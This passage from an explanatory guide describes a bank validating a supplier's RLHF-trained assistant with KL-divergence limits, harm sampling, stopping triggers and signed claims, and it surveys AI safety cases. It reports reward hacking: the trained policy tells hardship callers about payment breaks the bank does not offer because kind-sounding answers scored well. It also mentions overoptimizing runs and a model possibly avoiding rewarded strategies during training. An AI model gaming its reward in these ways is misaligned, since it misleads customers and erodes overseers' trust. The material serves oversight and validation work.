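| Mortgages | 25% | 8 | 84% |
| Fraud reports | 10% | 12 | 78% |
| Financial hardship | 5% | 26 | 42% |

Overall, staff prefer the new version 84% of the time, but on hardship questions it is worse than the reference model by more than three standard errors. Staff read those answers and find that the policy has learned to reassure people by offering payment breaks the bank does not provide. The reward model scored these answers highly because they sounded kind. The bank could locate the problem from the per-topic divergence, but not from the average divergence or the average preference. It decides to send hardship questions to a person.

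**Error tails.** Staff carefully rate 1,000 of the reference model's answers, and the reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If errors are normally distributed, the average error can rise by at most 2.1 points within 9 nats. The new version gained 2.4 points of proxy reward, so its true reward rose by at least 0.3 points. A 0.3-point gain corresponds to staff preferring the new version about 57% of the time.

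That guarantee is much weaker than the measured 84%, and it depends on errors following a normal distribution even at sizes that occur about once in 90,000 answers. A thousand ratings can't establish this, so staff also read the 200 highest-scoring of 100,000 answers from the new version, where badly overrated answers should be concentrated. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, which is another reason to put more weight on the human comparisons than on the bound.

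The KL ceiling is useless against rare harms. Under a ceiling of 9 nats, an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million could make up as much as 70% of the trained model's answers. Guaranteeing that it stays below one in 10,000 would require a ceiling of about 0.0004 nats, which leaves no room for training.

So the bank has to test for harm directly. It samples 37,500 answers to ordinary questions, a classifier flags suspicious ones, and staff read those. In a separate trial, the classifier caught 80% of harmful answers planted among normal ones. Staff find no harmful answers among those flagged, which puts the true rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At 500,000 answers a month, up to 50 could still be harmful, and management has to decide whether to accept this.

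If the bank wanted a guarantee, it could skip PPO and use best-of-16 on the reference model, which makes no answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under that model. It might not lose much proxy reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to that maximum throughout, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. But with best-of-16, generating each answer would take 16 times as much compute.

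### Step 5: fix the triggers

The bank and the supplier agree in advance on what will stop a run or reopen the review:

- **End the training run** when the upper confidence limit on its KL divergence reaches 9 nats, or when its gain in proxy reward exceeds 2.5 points, the most that either measured run had gained by 10 nats.
- **Pause the run** when a second reward model, fitted to separate comparisons, gives lower scores at two checkpoints in a row. Staff then compare the latest checkpoints.
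- **Withdraw a version** if staff confirm four harmful answers in a monthly sample of 10,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, this would happen by chance only 2% of the time.
- **Start a new review** if the supplier changes the reference model, the reward model or the training settings, if the bank adds tools or best-of-n, or if a new topic exceeds 2% of questions. The approval expires after twelve months in any case.

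The second reward model works like the split-data check that Lambert describes. The rule about two drops in a row comes from *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested it in a simulated computing cluster where 60% of RLHF runs eventually overoptimized. The rule stopped 99% of those runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping after a single drop risked more false alarms, and waiting for four drops almost never stopped a run. Watching for the training loss to level off missed 62% of the overoptimizing runs.

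Real runs will be harder to judge than the simulated ones, in which healthy runs kept improving to the end. On a flat stretch of the curve, three successive scores will be in decreasing order one time in six by chance. A false alarm there takes some of the bank's staff time but does little harm to quality, so the rule pauses the run instead of ending it.

*EvalStop* also reports that ending every RLHF run at the same fraction of its planned length wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. The 9-nat ceiling is also fixed, so it will end some runs that were still improving. That is a serious defect for a computing platform, but the bank is trying to avoid releasing a worse assistant, and stopping a run too early does not cause that.

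*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that early stopping guided by a reward-hacking detector did better than a KL penalty on two datasets, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as the judge. The bank could also pause a run when such a detector flags reward hacking, but it would need to test the detector on its own runs first.

### Step 6: decide what to sign

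The supplier's draft report contains seven statements. The validator treats them differently depending on what the tests measured:

| Supplier's statement | Decision |
|---|---|
| This version averages 8.1 nats from the reference model. | Sign, naming the prompts, estimator and standard error. |
| Staff prefer this version on card, mortgage and fraud questions. | Sign, with the percentages and the date of the test. |
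| Later versions within 9 nats will be better than the reference model. | Qualify: same reward model, settings and topics, for twelve months. |
| Fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful. | Qualify: this version, ordinary questions, and the two kinds of harm in the claim. |
| The 9-nat limit prevents rare harms. | Refuse. |
| Any policy within 9 nats is acceptable. | Refuse. |
| Training could safely continue to 100 nats. | Refuse. |

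The budget exists to support the third statement, but two measured runs are weak evidence for it, so the validator keeps a smaller test in place. Each monthly version still gets 400 comparisons per topic, and because the claim is "at least half", staff must prefer it at least 54.1% of the time in each topic for it to pass. The harm test must also be repeated for each version, because staying under the KL ceiling doesn't show that an earlier version's result still holds.

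The sixth statement sounds like the third, but it covers every possible policy at that distance rather than only those that this training process produces. That includes a policy that gives a harmful answer most of the time.

The approval itself can be short:

*Approved for card, mortgage and fraud questions for twelve months, up to 9 nats per response from the original reference model, subject to the monthly tests. Not approved for financial hardship. The KL limit supports the claim about average answer quality only. The claim about harmful answers rests on direct testing of each version.*

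A bank that has to launch before testing is complete can restrict the assistant's use in the meantime, as the Federal Reserve's guidance suggests for conventional models.

### When the developer shares only β

Suppose the supplier had revealed nothing except its penalty coefficient β. If the bank has the reward model and the reference model, it can at least estimate the divergence that β implies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a method that doesn't need the trained policy. The reviewer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores them, and gives each a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The estimated divergence is then

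$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln(n\,w_i).$$

The researchers write the formula differently, but it gives the same number. They found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, but that the estimate converges slowly when β is small.

A small β causes trouble because the formula caps the estimate at ln n, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. With 1,000 responses the maximum is 6.9 nats, however far the optimal policy really is from the reference model. A reviewer checking a 10-nat limit would need more than 22,000 responses per prompt before the estimate could even reach 10. Any estimate close to ln n should be treated as a lower bound.

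Even an accurate estimate describes the optimal policy for that β. The supplier's actual policy may differ, since PPO and GRPO fell far short of the optimum in the same researchers' tests. A coding error can also leave the penalty with no effect.

The validator should ask for access to the finished model's token probabilities. If the supplier's service returns them with each answer and the reference model is public, the bank can score the same answers under both models and calculate the divergence itself. If the supplier refuses, the validator should treat the model as one trained without a known limit. The validator can still sign statements about how a finished version performed in tests, but has no basis for extending them to the next version, so every monthly release would need the full set of tests.

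### Have developers published such limits?

No published safety case or validation report appears to state and defend a KL ceiling, though developers may have internal ones that do. Developers have only recently begun writing safety cases for advanced models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes Anthropic's pilot sabotage report as the first document from a leading laboratory that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control. The report took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

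Anthropic's later reports discuss how training could go wrong. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes reviewing training environments for exploitable rewards before use and monitoring the model's behavior during reinforcement learning. Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed some faulty environments and that some reward hacking occurred. These checks look for faults in the reward and signs that the model is exploiting them, whereas a budget would limit how far training optimizes a reward whose faults nobody has found. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the supporting claim "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk".

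Google DeepMind's case rests on what the model is unable to do, so it needs no limit on training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) instead argues from the training method and lists the assumptions this requires. One is that the model will try highly rewarded strategies during training rather than avoid them to keep them from being reinforced. A KL budget could be another assumption to test in such an argument.

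A developer who wanted to publish a safety case could use an existing format. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable templates for cases that involve risk thresholds, regular model updates and evaluation without a known right answer, all of which apply to the bank's assistant.
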